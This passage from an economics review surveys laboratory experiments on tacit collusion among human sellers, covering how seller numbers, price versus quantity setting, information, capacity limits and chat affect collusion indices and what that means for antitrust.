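| Setting quantities instead of prices | −8.0 | −12.7 to −3.4 | −23.3 to 7.3 |

### The number of sellers

Duopolies in Engel's data have an average index of 55.8%. The average is about 44% with three sellers and 30% with four. The drop from two sellers to four remains statistically significant after accounting for clustering, but the drop from two to three does not. Beyond four sellers, the averages are erratic because few experiments have had that many.

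Engel also fitted a straight line in which each additional seller lowers the index by 6.6 points. Engel reports 66.8% as the line's prediction for a duopoly, but that appears to be its value at zero sellers. At two sellers the line predicts 53.6% (66.8 − 13.2), which is close to the actual duopoly average.

A third calculation controls for product type, the information sellers receive and several other features. With these controls, markets with fewer than four sellers were 20 points more collusive than larger ones, and the difference remains statistically significant when standard errors are clustered.

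However, much of this pattern could arise without collusion, because the data mix price and quantity games. In a quantity game with identical goods, straight-line demand and constant costs, the Nash outcome is 67% of the way from the Walrasian to the joint-profit quantity with two sellers, 50% with three and 40% with four. If all sellers played Nash, the figure would therefore fall by 17 points from two sellers to three and by 27 points from two to four, much like the falls Engel found. In a price game with identical goods and constant costs, the figure is zero for any number of sellers.

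Price-setting experiments avoid this problem when their prices are measured relative to the Nash price. Horstmann's doctoral thesis, *Tacit Collusion in Oligopolies and Regulated Industries* (2016), collected nine studies that varied the number of sellers, six of them with price-setting markets. Three of the six have come up already: those of Fouraker and Siegel, Dufwenberg and Gneezy, and Fonseca and Normann. The others are by Dolbear and colleagues (1968), Davis (2009), and Orzen, whose *Counterintuitive number effects in experimental oligopolies* (2025) first appeared in 2008. Orzen chose a market in which one-shot theory can predict higher prices with more sellers. The table gives Horstmann's price index for each study, using the versions with full information and, where possible, fixed rivals.

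| Price-setting experiment | Two sellers | Three sellers | Four sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fouraker and Siegel | 41% | 4% | – |
| Dolbear and colleagues | 30% | – | −4% |
| Dufwenberg and Gneezy | 26% | 7% | 8% |
| Orzen | 35% | – | −3% |
| Davis | 11% | 1% | 1% |
| Fonseca and Normann | 50% | – | 6% |

The simple average is 32% for two sellers and 2% for four. Human duopolies price above the Nash level in all six experiments, while collusion almost disappears with four sellers. The duopoly average is a better guide to price-setting pairs than Engel's 55.8%, and it is near the bottom of the range that first-time rivals reached in the experiments described earlier. It includes Dufwenberg and Gneezy's experiment, in which participants changed rivals every round, so they had little chance to build trust.

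In another price-setting experiment, *24*, sellers had decreasing returns, so each extra unit cost more to produce. This made a wide range of prices stable even in a single round. Average prices still fell as the number of sellers rose from two to four, because sellers colluded less. The paper is named after the most common market price with more than two sellers.

The evidence is less clear on whether three sellers collude more than four. In the thesis, Horstmann found no reliable difference, but only three of the nine studies had tested both market sizes. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018), the published version of this work, reports that collusion falls strictly from two sellers to three and from three to four. The team's own experiments had grown from 296 participants to 368, which may explain part of the change. Both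 versions found a clear gap between duopolies and larger markets.

Those experiments also produced some of the most collusive human duopolies on record. The thesis describes twelve pairs of students who set prices for differentiated products over 60 rounds and saw each other's prices and profits. The Nash price was 25 and the monopoly price was 50, and the pairs' prices averaged about 46. Their index, measured from the Nash price, was 83%, compared with 61% for three sellers and 43% for four.

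Weak incentives to undercut may be one reason. Under the thesis's demand formula, each seller earns 1,500 when both charge 50. If only one seller cuts its price, it gains most by charging about 33, which raises its profit for that round by a third, to 2,000. A cut of one unit adds only 4%, whereas in Fonseca and Normann's market it almost doubles the profit.

### Coordination or incentives

Adding a seller means more people have to coordinate, and it also changes the payoffs from colluding and undercutting. In the sixty-buyer game, for example, a third seller would reduce each seller's profit at the monopoly price from 120 to 80, while undercutting would still bring in 180.

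Nobuyuki Hanaki and Aidas Masiliūnas separated these explanations in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, with 360 participants in quantity-setting markets. They measured incentives with the Friedman index, which is a seller's gain from colluding instead of playing Nash, divided by its gain from the best deviation. A higher value favours collusion. In ordinary quantity-setting markets the index is 0.89 with two sellers and 0.64 with four, so sellers in smaller markets also have stronger incentives to collude.

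They then adjusted the demand formula so that a seller's profit depended on its rivals' average output rather than their total output. This kept the Friedman index at 0.64 for two, three and four sellers. The Walrasian, Nash and collusive quantities also stayed the same.

| Collusion index from the Walrasian quantity | Two sellers | Three sellers | Four sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary markets | 63% | – | −8% |
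| Markets with constant incentives | 43% | 41% | 40% |

The large difference in the ordinary markets disappeared once incentives were constant. Even the labels on the choices mattered more than the number of sellers. When Hanaki and Masiliūnas renumbered the output levels so that higher numbers meant lower output, the index rose by 14 points.

The number of sellers still affected individual choices. In the constant-incentive markets, participants chose a quantity close to the collusive one in 5.8 of 20 rounds with one rival and in 3.0 rounds with three. Participants in duopolies also made choices at the competitive extreme more often, and the two effects offset each other in the average.

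Hanaki and Masiliūnas conclude that antitrust authorities should look at incentives to collude more than at the number of firms. Their experiment supports incentives as an explanation of the number effect, at least in quantity-setting markets, but it is less useful for predicting the effect of a merger. To keep incentives constant, they had to create a duopoly in which a rival's output lowered a seller's price three times as much as the seller's own output did, and a real merger involves no such adjustment. None of these studies ran the same test with price-setting sellers. When those sellers offer identical goods, the temptation to undercut grows with every seller who shares the market.

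### Products, costs and asymmetry

Merger guidelines in the European Union say that firms coordinate on price more easily when their products are identical. Engel's estimates suggest the opposite, with an average index of 46% for identical products and 65% for differentiated ones. Most or all of this gap could come from using cost as the benchmark. In the earlier linear example, where the Nash price is 4 and the monopoly price is 6, two sellers who play Nash have an index of 67% measured from cost, even though they aren't colluding.

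Measured from the Nash price, the index for differentiated duopolies was 30% in the experiment by Dolbear and colleagues, 35% in Orzen's and 83% in Horstmann's. Identical-product duopolies in the earlier table range from 11% to 50%. The Karlsruhe pairs in Horstmann's experiment show that collusion can be very high when products are differentiated, but the comparison does not establish that differentiation causes it.

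Constant unit costs raise the index by 17 points in Engel's data. The clustered interval runs from about 2 to 33 points, so the direction is more certain than the size. Engel's explanation is that sellers with constant costs gain more from colluding, because they make no profit at the Walrasian price. When unit costs rise with output, sellers still make some profit at that price on the units that cost less to produce, so they lose less by failing to collude. Limits on how much each seller can produce lower the index by 17 points, and the clustered interval for this estimate also excludes zero.

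The pooled estimate for asymmetry, meaning that sellers differ in cost, quality or size, is close to zero but imprecise. With clustering, an effect of 13 points in either direction would fit the data. Engel acknowledges that opposite effects from different studies can cancel out in such an average.

Horstmann varied one kind of asymmetry within a single design and found a clear effect. In price-setting markets with three or four sellers, one seller received a better product, worth 50% more profit at the Nash prices. The profit-based index fell by 12 to 29 points with three sellers and by 12 to 22 points with four, depending on the benchmark. The fall in prices was statistically reliable only with four sellers. The asymmetric sessions took place later than the others, so differences between groups of participants may have contributed to these results. The experiment included no asymmetric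 duopolies.

This contrast shows the main weakness of pooling. Engel's estimates for single features compare whole markets that usually differ in other ways too, such as demand curves, sellers' information or the number of rounds. Even the number of sellers, one of the stronger predictors, accounts for only 11% of the variation between treatments. A regression can control for features that experimenters report, but 140 papers are too few to test every combination of them.

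### Setting prices or setting quantities

Suetens and Potters (2007), in *Bertrand colludes more than Cournot*, reduced this problem by using only experiments that had run both games under the same procedures. They re-analysed data from four experiments: Fouraker and Siegel; Huck et al.; Davis (2002); and Altavilla, Luini and Sbriglia. Each had one version in which sellers learned little about their rivals and another in which they learned much more. Suetens and Potters measured collusion relative to the Nash benchmark, once using prices and once using profits.

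Price-setting sellers were more collusive than quantity-setting sellers in nearly every comparison. Among Fouraker and Siegel's well-informed duopolies, the price index was 52% in the price game and −24% in the quantity game. Horstmann's price index for the same price-setting pairs is 41%, but both calculations give 44% when based on profit. In the duopolies of Altavilla and colleagues, the index was only 8% for well-informed price setters, but it was −86% and −188% in the two versions of the quantity game.

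The exceptions come from markets with four sellers. In the experiment by Huck et al., the difference was too small to be reliable when sellers had little information. In Davis's experiment, the quantity setters had the higher price index, but that difference could also be due to chance.

Standard incentives do not explain the result. The Friedman index for Fouraker and Siegel's duopolies is 1.00 in the quantity game and 0.77 in the price game, so collusion should have been easier for the quantity setters. Suetens and Potters suggest that the explanation may be how a self-interested rival responds to a cooperative move.

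Prices are usually strategic complements, meaning that a higher price by one seller makes a higher price more profitable for the other. In the linear example, a seller's best price is 3 plus a quarter of the rival's price. If the rival raises its price from 4 to 6, the seller's best price rises from 4 to 4.5, which still undercuts the rival. Quantities are usually strategic substitutes. With identical goods and straight-line demand, if one seller cuts output by two units, the other does best to produce one unit more. A profit-maximizing rival therefore partly follows a cooperative move in the price game but exploits it in the quantity game. Suetens and Potters cite a model by Bester and Güth in which cooperative preferences are more likely to survive evolution when actions are strategic complements.

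They also considered two other explanations. The Nash price and the Nash quantity are both near the low end of the available choices in most of these experiments, so sellers who choose at random would seem collusive in price games and competitive in quantity games. But the gap between the games is largest in later rounds, when participants have had time to learn. Copying the most successful seller could also make quantity games more competitive, but sellers can only do that if they know who earned most, and the price games were often more collusive even when they didn't.

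Whether price setters or quantity setters appear more collusive depends on the benchmark. In Horstmann's meta-analysis, quantity-setting markets scored 23 points lower than price-setting markets when the price index started from the Nash price, and 26 points higher when it started from the Walrasian price. Price setters move further above their Nash outcome, but quantity setters have a more profitable Nash outcome to begin with. Suetens and Potters's title therefore doesn't mean that buyers generally pay more when sellers set prices, although buyers did pay more in one comparison with differentiated products in Altavilla and colleagues' data.

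### Students, managers and small stakes

Most participants in the pooled experiments are also students playing for small sums, which may limit how far the results apply to firms. Engel replies that raising the stakes in related games has usually not changed the qualitative results. The study Engel cites is from Russia and is about fair behaviour, so it is only indirect evidence about pricing experiments.

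Engel's broader defence of experiments is that their purpose is to identify causes. Random assignment can show that a feature of a market changes behaviour, which is hard to establish from real prices. Authorities can then check whether field evidence agrees. This is a good reason to rely on the direction of an effect, but a weaker reason to expect real duopolies to reach any particular index value.

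Putting managers in the same experiment is a direct test. In Engel's data, managers collude 21 points more than other participants after controlling for experience, group decisions and similar characteristics. With clustering, the confidence interval runs from −6 to 48 points, so the data are consistent with anything from slightly less collusion to far more.

Waichman and colleagues compared the two groups within one quantity-setting experiment in 2014. Horstmann's calculations give these results for markets without communication, measured from the Walrasian price:

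| Participants | Two sellers | Three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 62% | 37% |
| Managers | 65% | 47% |

Managers were slightly more collusive than students in duopolies and about ten points more collusive with three sellers. Each cell has only 10 to 13 markets, so both gaps are weak evidence about managers in general. Waichman and colleagues also counted how often groups chose collusive quantities. According to Hanaki and Masiliūnas, student duopolies did so significantly more often than student markets with three sellers, but the difference was not significant among managers. The sample gives no sign that student experiments overstate collusion, but the number of sellers may matter less among professionals.

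Firms also tend to set prices through teams, and in Engel's data, sellers who decide as a group collude 21 points less. This estimate holds up when standard errors are clustered. The averages for managers and groups are similar in size and opposite in direction, but adding them would assume that managers behave in teams as students do. The comparison by Waichman and colleagues comes from a quantity game, and Engel's estimates pool price and quantity games, so neither measures how managers or management teams would behave in a repeated price-setting duopoly.

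## Experiments that change the rules, the horizon or the information

An experimenter can learn more about causes by changing a single rule than from pooled data, and can also track how two sellers respond to each other from round to round.

### The cost of undercutting

The critical discount factor of a collusive price is the lowest discount factor that sustains it. In theory, sellers can collude if their discount factor is above this value, and how far above doesn't matter. Economists nevertheless often treat a higher critical value as a sign of a more fragile cartel. Bruttel (2009) tested this interpretation in *The critical discount factor as a measure for cartel stability?*, using two price-setting duopolies in which collusion should have been equally stable.

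In Bruttel's experiment, sellers took turns setting prices, so each price stood for two rounds. They chose whole-number prices from 0 to 10, buyers wanted 2 × (10 − p) units at the lower price p, and production cost nothing. At the monopoly price of 5, each seller earned 25 a round. Eighty-two students played in fixed pairs and knew there would be 50 rounds. In one version, the seller with the higher price earned nothing. In the other, that seller received a payment that grew with the gap between the two prices, which made any punishment less severe.

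Suppose a seller cuts its price from 5 to 4, the rival answers with 1, and both then return to 5. The undercutter earns 48 in the round when it cuts its price. Over the next two rounds, it earns nothing in the first version, and 7 and then 10 in the second. It would have earned 75 if both sellers had stayed at 5 for all three rounds, so undercutting costs it 27 in the first version and 10 in the second. The critical discount factors are 0.58 and 0.78, respectively. Participants collected all their money at the end, so Bruttel took their actual discount factor to be 1.

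| Average in the first 33 rounds | Undercutting costs 27 | Undercutting costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Undercuts of established cooperation, per pair | 0.68 | 1.50 |
| All undercuts, including those after brief attempts to cooperate | 3.37 | 4.14 |
| Length of a cooperative spell, in rounds | 11.5 | 8.7 |
| Rounds of mutual low pricing in a price war | 2.4 | 1.7 |

Pairs that had settled into cooperation broke it more than twice as often when undercutting cost them little. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and it holds over all 50 rounds. Cooperative spells did not differ significantly in length. Pairs fought fewer but longer price wars when undercutting was costly. The critical discount factor thus helped to predict how often cooperation broke down, though average prices were close in the two versions.

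Bruttel focused on the first 33 rounds because many participants reported getting bored around then. Some then undercut a cooperating rival just to make something happen. The theory does not account for this motive, which may also affect other long, unchanging experiments.

### Known endings and changing rivals

Bruttel's participants knew when the game would end. Many pairs still cooperated until shortly before then, although in theory a known end rules out collusion from the start. Cooperation broke down for the last time an average of 4.9 rounds before the end where undercutting was costly, and 2.3 rounds before it where undercutting was cheap.

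Prisoner's dilemma experiments support this pattern. Selten and Stoecker (1986), whom Huck et al. cite, found that a long game with a known end and a game with random stopping produced different play only in the final rounds. Normann and Wallace reached a similar conclusion, according to Bruttel. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, cite an experiment by Bigoni and colleagues in which pairs cooperated more if they knew when the game would end. Participants could change their choice at any moment, so a defector had little time to profit before the other player responded. A known ending therefore seems to reduce cooperation mainly in the last few rounds, although none of these comparisons used a pricing game.

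How long a game actually lasts can also affect behaviour in the next one. In Martínez-Martínez and Normann's own prisoner's dilemma experiment, where games lasted a minute on average, cooperation was about 3 percentage points higher for each extra minute the previous game had lasted. If the same is true of pricing, the 56-round first supergame in the experiment by Normann and colleagues may have helped to raise prices in later supergames.

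Keeping the same rival should make collusion easier, because a seller who meets a new rival every round cannot punish the previous one for undercutting. Orland chose fixed pairs for this reason. The price experiments fit this expectation only loosely. Dufwenberg and Gneezy's participants, whose rivals changed, reached an index of 26%, compared with 30% to 50% in most of the designs with a fixed first rival. The games also differ in their price scales, costs and length, so this gap is a poor estimate of the effect of keeping the same rival.

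### Twelve hundred rounds of a quantity game

Most of these experiments last between 20 and 60 rounds. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2012) ran a Cournot experiment with 1,200 rounds of four seconds each. Half of the 72 participants played in duopolies and half in markets with three sellers. They faced new rivals after 400 and 800 rounds. Participants didn't know the profit formula, but they saw each seller's quantity and profit after every round.

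In the duopolies, the Walrasian quantity was 6 per seller, the Nash quantity 3 and the joint-profit-maximizing quantity 0.1. The table shows the median quantities as collusion indices.

| Rounds | Median quantity | Index from Walrasian quantity | Index from Nash quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 4.54 | 25% | −53% |
| 1–400 | 3.17 | 48% | −6% |
| 401–800 | 0.57 | 92% | 84% |
| 801–1,200 | 0.28 | 97% | 94% |

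These duopolies looked highly competitive in the first 50 rounds. By the last 400 rounds, the median seller was close to full collusion and earned almost three times as much as at the start, so a 50-round experiment would have missed the collusion. Markets with three sellers also moved toward collusion but stopped well short of the quantity that maximizes joint profit.

Friedman and colleagues traced the change to how people adjusted their quantities. During the first 50 rounds, participants mostly moved towards the highest quantity in the market, which belongs to the most profitable seller whenever the price is above cost. Later they moved towards the other seller's quantity. They also tended to continue a change that had raised their profit and to reverse one that had lowered it. When two sellers who match each other both cut output, both earn more, so they keep cutting.

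The participants colluded without understanding much of the theory economists use to explain collusion. They never learned the best one-round reply to a rival's quantity. In a paid quiz at the end, most knew they could gain by deviating from the joint-profit point, but very few knew that the Nash quantity was the best reply to itself.

Price-setting pairs in the sixty-buyer game needed far fewer rounds, probably because four or five payoffs are easy to understand. The long horizon matters more in complicated markets, where 30 or 40 rounds may cover only the early stage of learning. The comparison is still uncertain, because participants in most pricing experiments know how profits depend on prices.

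### What sellers see

In 1964 the economist George Stigler argued that secret price cuts are the greatest obstacle to collusion. On this view, sellers who can see each other's prices should collude more. The theory of imitation predicts the opposite if sellers can also see who earns most. In a price-setting market with identical goods, a seller who undercuts a shared price above cost earns more than the other seller, so sellers who imitate the highest earner will cut their prices too.

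Huck et al. tested these ideas in markets with four sellers and differentiated products. Participants could use a profit calculator that also found the best reply to any average choice by their rivals. In the basic version, they learned only their rivals' average price or quantity. In the other version, they also learned what each rival had chosen and earned.

In the quantity game, the extra information raised average output in the last 20 rounds from 74.7 to 83.4, about 60% of the way from the Nash quantity (74.5) to the quantity imitation theory predicts (89.4). In the price game, the average price fell from 45.2 to 41.3, but the difference was not statistically significant. Prices in both versions were close to the Nash price of 39.25 and far below the monopoly price of 151, so there was almost no collusion for the extra information to reduce.

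Individual choices show the same contrast. With full information, half of the quantity choices were within 10% of the most successful seller's choice in the previous round, and only 32% were that close to the best reply. In the price game, 64% of choices were that close to the best reply and 60% to the most successful seller's previous price. Huck et al. suggest that price setters may resist imitation because it usually means cutting the price, which visibly lowers the profit on each unit. Producing more also lowers the price, but the effect is harder to see.

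Fiala and Suetens (2017), in *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games*, pooled 50 treatments from 18 oligopoly studies to separate the effect of information about choices from that of information about earnings. They measured collusion on a scale where 0 is the Nash outcome and 1 is full collusion. Showing every seller's earnings lowered this measure by 0.4 to 0.8, depending on which other features they controlled for. Showing individual choices raised it by about 0.5 in most of the calculations that also controlled for earnings information.

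Showing earnings has a more reliable effect than showing average choices. The effect remained when Fiala and Suetens removed the studies designed to vary feedback, while the apparent benefit of showing average choices disappeared. They found no significant effect of showing earnings in the first round, before anyone had seen any, which suggests that people respond to the figures they see and not to the prospect of seeing them. Imitation could explain this response, but so could envy or closer attention to one's own profit.

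All 50 treatments had more than two sellers, and about three-quarters were games of strategic substitutes, as quantity games usually are. A seller in a symmetric duopoly can already work out the rival's profit from the two prices, so displaying it mainly makes it more noticeable. Horstmann's twelve pairs saw each other's profits and still reached an index of 83%. Showing earnings therefore does not prevent collusion between two price setters, though it might still reduce it.

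Participants can also learn from markets other than their own. In *Group dynamics in experimental studies*, Bruttel (2009) reused Dufwenberg and Gneezy's game and varied whether participants saw the prices in all markets or only their rival's price. Participants who saw only their rival's price became competitive, while prices did not converge to the Nash price when participants saw all markets. In a longer, 25-round version, prices in the all-markets condition cycled.

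Bruttel explains this partly by leadership, since one participant can set an example for the whole group if everybody can see a high price. Participants also adjust towards prices that would have earned more in the previous round, and a few high prices elsewhere make a higher price look worthwhile. In the sixty-buyer experiments, prices rose even though participants saw only their own market, but each pair stayed together for a whole supergame. Information about the whole group may partly make up for the lack of a fixed rival.

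### Capacity limits and price cycles

Sellers in the markets described so far could serve every buyer. Fonseca and Normann (2013), in *Excess Capacity and Pricing in Bertrand-Edgeworth Markets*, limited how much each seller could sell. Their market was otherwise like the earlier one with 300 buyers and a hundred prices. Six fixed pairs played each version of the market for at least 30 rounds.

When capacity is limited, the higher-priced seller can still make sales. If each seller can serve 225 of the 300 buyers, the cheaper one leaves 75 for the other, who can charge them 100 and earn 7,500. Selling 225 units earns more than that only at a price above 33. Sellers who keep undercutting each other should therefore stop at about 33, where one of them earns more by going back to 100, and the undercutting starts again. Economists call this pattern an Edgeworth cycle. If sellers spend equal time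 at each price from 33 to 100, the average price is about 67.

In the one-round Nash equilibrium, by contrast, sellers choose their prices at random, with probabilities that depend on capacity, because a rival would undercut any predictable price. The table compares both predictions with the average price that buyers paid from round 11 onwards. It also gives a collusion index that uses the average Nash price as its baseline.

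| Capacity per seller | Nash average | Cycle average | Observed average | Index from Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 | 84 | 86 | 85 | 4% |
| 201 | 69 | 76 | 78 | 30% |
| 225 | 55 | 67 | 61 | 12% |
| 250 | 40 | 60 | 54 | 23% |
| 300 | 0 | 50 | 40 | 40% |

Tighter capacity raised prices a great deal, but mostly by raising the competitive price. When each firm could sell 175 units, buyers paid 85 and the index is only 4%. When each could sell 300, buyers paid less than half as much, but the index is 40%. Ranking these markets by price would therefore put them in the wrong order for collusion. The index does not fall steadily as capacity tightens, and the pairs with 201 units played at a different university several years earlier, so small differences between rows mean little.

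Sellers followed the cycle imperfectly, moving on average a little under half of the way to the price the theory prescribed. One participant with 225 units described undercutting until the rival's price reached about 30, then jumping to 100 to earn a guaranteed 7,500. Fonseca and Normann regard such cycles as an imperfect form of tacit collusion, because prices stay above the Nash average and each seller can roughly predict what the other will do. But a seller who responds only to the rival's last price, with no thought of cooperation, would produce the same pattern.

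Cycles also appeared when each seller had 300 units, where capacity no longer mattered. A seller who earns almost nothing near a price of zero loses almost nothing by jumping to 100. The average of 50.4 in the earlier experiment with a hundred prices could therefore have come from prices that fell and jumped back, without the two sellers ever agreeing on a level.

### Splitting a tied market

In Orland's market, sellers who tie at any price each earn 32 cents more on average under the random draw than under the equal split, because only the winner of the draw pays the fixed cost. Orland therefore expected the random draw to produce more ties and higher prices.

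Only the first prediction held. Pairs tied in an average of 11.4 of 40 rounds with the draw and 5.5 with the equal split. After a tie, participants left their price unchanged 42% of the time with the draw and 23% with the split. But many of the ties under the draw were at about 3, close to the Nash price, and these offset the ties near the monopoly price of 9.

The result also depends on costs. Orland cites an experiment by Daniela Puzzello in which unit costs were constant. Sellers in that experiment coordinated on the monopoly price more often under the equal split, especially when they had fewer prices to choose from.

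### How people keep prices high

Bruttel's sellers moved in turn, so each price was a direct reply to the rival's current one. The table compares the most common replies in both versions with those in the equilibrium Bruttel used as a benchmark.

| Rival's price | Equilibrium reply | Most common actual replies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 (76%), 4 (23%) |
| 4 | 1 | 3 (69%), 4 (22%) |
| 3 | 1 | 2 (61%), 3 (27%) |
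| 2 | 1 | 1 (46%), 2 (34%) |
| 1 | 5, almost always | 1 (65%), 5 or more (26%) |

Participants usually cooperated when their rival had, even though cutting from 5 to 4 would have nearly doubled that round's profit. Most replies depended in a regular way on the rival's last price, so a strategy based only on the previous round describes behaviour fairly well. Punishments were weaker than in theory. Hardly anyone answered a price of 4 by dropping straight to 1. Most undercut by one step, which is also the most profitable reply in the current round, so the data do not show whether they were deliberately punishing their rival or just competing.

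Players using win-stay lose-shift would have punished and forgiven much faster. People took several rounds to reach the lowest prices and often stayed there, because whoever raised the price first lost the next sales. But they eventually raised prices again, which grim trigger does not allow. Bruttel cites an experiment by Chincarini in which participants used trigger strategies in only about 30% of cases.

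Leniency helps when people make mistakes or test each other. In the long Cournot experiment by Friedman and colleagues, a seller who matched the rival's quantity thereby punished an increase and forgave a reduction. Pairs that had reached full collusion could recover from an occasional deviation, which brought the deviator only a short-lived gain.

One seller still has to move toward cooperation first. If sellers cannot communicate, one can signal by charging a high price and accepting the loss. Some of Bruttel's participants wrote that they had priced above the monopoly level to persuade their rival to cooperate. When the rival's price was 6, 83% of replies were exactly 5. In some of the markets that Friedman and colleagues examined, one seller took the lead by cutting output on its own.

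Sellers signal for a higher price more often when signalling loses them less profit. In Fonseca and Normann's capacity experiment, a seller who alone charged the monopoly price of 100 still served 125 buyers when each seller had 175 units, but served nobody when each had 300. Unmatched prices of 100 made up 15% of all posted prices in the first case and 3% in the second. Most of these signals failed to establish the monopoly price. Both sellers charged 100 in 16% of rounds with 175 units each, mostly because of one pair, and in no more than 2% of rounds with any larger capacity.

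### Doubt about the rival

A seller who starts with a high price risks being undercut, because it doesn't know whether its rival will also start high. Economists call this strategic uncertainty. The usual critical discount factor doesn't account for it, because that factor is based only on whether a seller would gain by deviating when both are already cooperating.

The patient and impatient plans for the sixty-buyer game, which open at 4 and 3, show the difference. Against a rival who is certainly patient, patience pays when d is at least 0.4. If the seller thinks that both kinds of rival are equally likely, patience pays only when

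120/(1 − d) + 30d/(1 − d) ≥ 270 + 60d/(1 − d), that is, when d ≥ 0.625.

The left side is the sum of what a patient seller earns against each kind of rival, and the right side is the same sum for an impatient seller. Uncertainty raises the required patience by more than half, but a continuation probability of 0.95 is still well above it.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann isolated this doubt in a prisoner's dilemma rather than a pricing game. They scaled the payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. Let g be the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator, and l the loss from cooperating alone. For two players, the usual critical discount factor is g/(1 + g), which doesn't depend on l. If a player thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect, the critical discount factor becomes (g + l)/(g + l + 1).

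In one version, g and l were both 1, which puts the usual threshold at 1/2 and the second threshold at 2/3. Another version raised l to 2, which leaves the usual threshold at 1/2 but raises the second to 3/4. Across all group sizes, cooperation was about 9 percentage points lower in that version. Since the usual threshold was the same, fear of cooperating alone is the likely cause. The main test kept the payoffs constant while adding players, each of whom might defect. Average cooperation fell from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine.

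Experience reduced the doubt, at least in small groups. Cooperation in pairs was 29 points higher in their last seven games than in their first seven. Opening prices in the sixty-buyer game also rose over successive supergames.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann also let some participants choose any degree of cooperation between none and full. Cooperation was much lower with this option, even in pairs. Cautious players could have used it to build trust in small steps, but too few participants were willing to raise their own level first. Sellers with many possible prices face a similar problem, which may be one reason full collusion was so rare in the market with a hundred prices.

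### Imitation, error and concern for the rival

High prices might also arise without any strategy. Copying the most profitable seller is an unlikely cause, since it pushes prices down. It explains the early rounds of the quantity experiments better than it explains anything in the price duopolies. Copying the rival's price regardless of profit could keep prices high, because it rewards the rival for a high price and punishes a low one. A seller who did this out of habit would help to sustain collusion as effectively as one who had planned it.

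Error can produce high indices when the competitive price is at the bottom of the scale. Two sellers who picked at random from the whole numbers between 0 and 100 would generate an average market price of about 33. The observed averages of 40 and 50 are higher, but with six pairs each, they are not far enough above 33 to rule out random choice. Sellers clearly reacted to each other's last price, which is better evidence that they were not choosing at random. In the other markets, random choice would give average prices well below what pairs charged, at about 1.5 in the sixty-buyer game and 3.0 in Orland's market.

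A related explanation is that sellers have little reason to stay at the competitive price. Fonseca and Normann cite an experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues in which a price floor above cost led to lower prices. Sellers who raise their price from the competitive level risk losing a profit if there is a floor, but have nothing to lose if there isn't. Some of the high prices in Bertrand experiments may therefore come from sellers who tried a higher price because they had nothing to lose, at least in markets where the only competitive price yields almost no profit.

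People may also care about the other participant's earnings. Bruttel notes that participants in many experiments value the total payoff, which is highest at the monopoly price. Cooperation broke down in the last rounds of both Bruttel's experiment and the long Cournot experiment. Kindness alone would not disappear as the end approaches, so this pattern fits people who cooperate because they expect something in return.

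Martínez-Martínez and Normann also surveyed their participants. Those who described themselves as trusting cooperated more, while altruism had no statistically reliable effect. This is some evidence that cooperation depends more on beliefs about the other player than on concern for that player's earnings. However, participants who said they liked taking risks cooperated less, which is odd if cooperation is the risky choice.

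## Experiments that let sellers communicate

Letting sellers chat does not change the profit each earns at any given pair of prices. Undercutting is just as profitable after a promise not to undercut, and nobody enforces the promise. In theory, the repeated game usually has the same equilibria with or without communication. If prices still rise when sellers can talk, the increase shows how much sellers who cannot talk lose because they cannot agree on a price or do not trust each other to keep to it.

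### The same pairs with and without chat

After the silent phase in Exeter, in which duopoly prices averaged about 50 out of 100, Fonseca and Normann ran a surprise second phase. The same pairs played 24 more rounds and could exchange typed messages for a minute before each one. They could write anything except insults or clues to their identity. Groups of four, six and eight sellers went through the same two phases, with six groups of each size.

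| Sellers | Market price without chat | Market price with chat | Share of the gap to 100 that chat closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 87% |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 80% |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 64% |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 55% |

Prices rose in all 24 markets once sellers could chat. In the duopolies, average profit per seller rose from about 7,600 units a round (15 pence) to 14,000 (28 pence). Before chat, the pairs had never sold at 100, but with it they did so in 60% of rounds and sold at 99 in another 15%. Average prices also varied less between pairs, with the standard deviation falling from 21 to 9.

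The chat phase always came second for the duopolies, so practice may explain some of the increase. Fonseca and Normann checked this only with four sellers. Six of these groups played both phases without chat, and their average price rose only from 2.8 to 5.7. But experience did raise duopoly prices in the sixty-buyer game, so chat may account for a little less than the full 43-point increase.

### Why four sellers gain the most

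Chat raised the price by 43 points with two sellers, 75 with four, 63 with six and 54 with eight. Silent duopolies already collude to some extent, so they have less to gain. Larger groups start close to zero and could gain almost 100 points, but they find it harder to reach an agreement and keep it. Groups of four could make an agreement work but could not collude without one. The evidence for this pattern is modest because there were only six markets of each size. The difference between the gains with two and four sellers is borderline significant (p = 0.055), and the gains with six and eight sellers do not differ reliably from the duopolies' gain.

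The pattern matters for antitrust because firms that talk risk a fine. An expected fine worth 50 price points would exceed what the average duopoly gains from talking, but not what the average group of four gains. Fonseca and Normann suggest that this may explain why studies of detected cartels find no simple link between the number of firms and collusion, since firms in the most concentrated markets may not need to break the law to collude.

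The eight-seller groups averaged 55 with chat, slightly more than the duopolies averaged without it. Based on incentives alone, we would expect a different result. With n sellers, grim trigger sustains a common price only if the discount factor is at least (n − 1)/n, which is 1/2 for two sellers and 7/8 for eight. The continuation probability after the guaranteed rounds was 5/6, which is well above the threshold for two sellers but below the threshold for eight.

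### What sellers say to each other

Most conversations began with somebody proposing a price of 100. In 14 of the 24 markets, every seller charged 100 in the first round with chat. Sellers rarely settled on any other common price.

One duopoly instead took turns for 20 rounds, with one seller charging 99 and taking the whole market while the other charged 100. Neither ever cheated. Taking turns requires more patience than a common price. A seller who is due to sell nothing this round can undercut and take the market now, or wait and sell in every second round from the next one on. Ignoring the one-unit price differences, waiting is at least as profitable if d/(1 − d²) ≥ 1, which requires d to be at least about 0.62, compared with 0.5 for a common price. Orland's silent pairs seldom managed to alternate, even though it would have earned them more.

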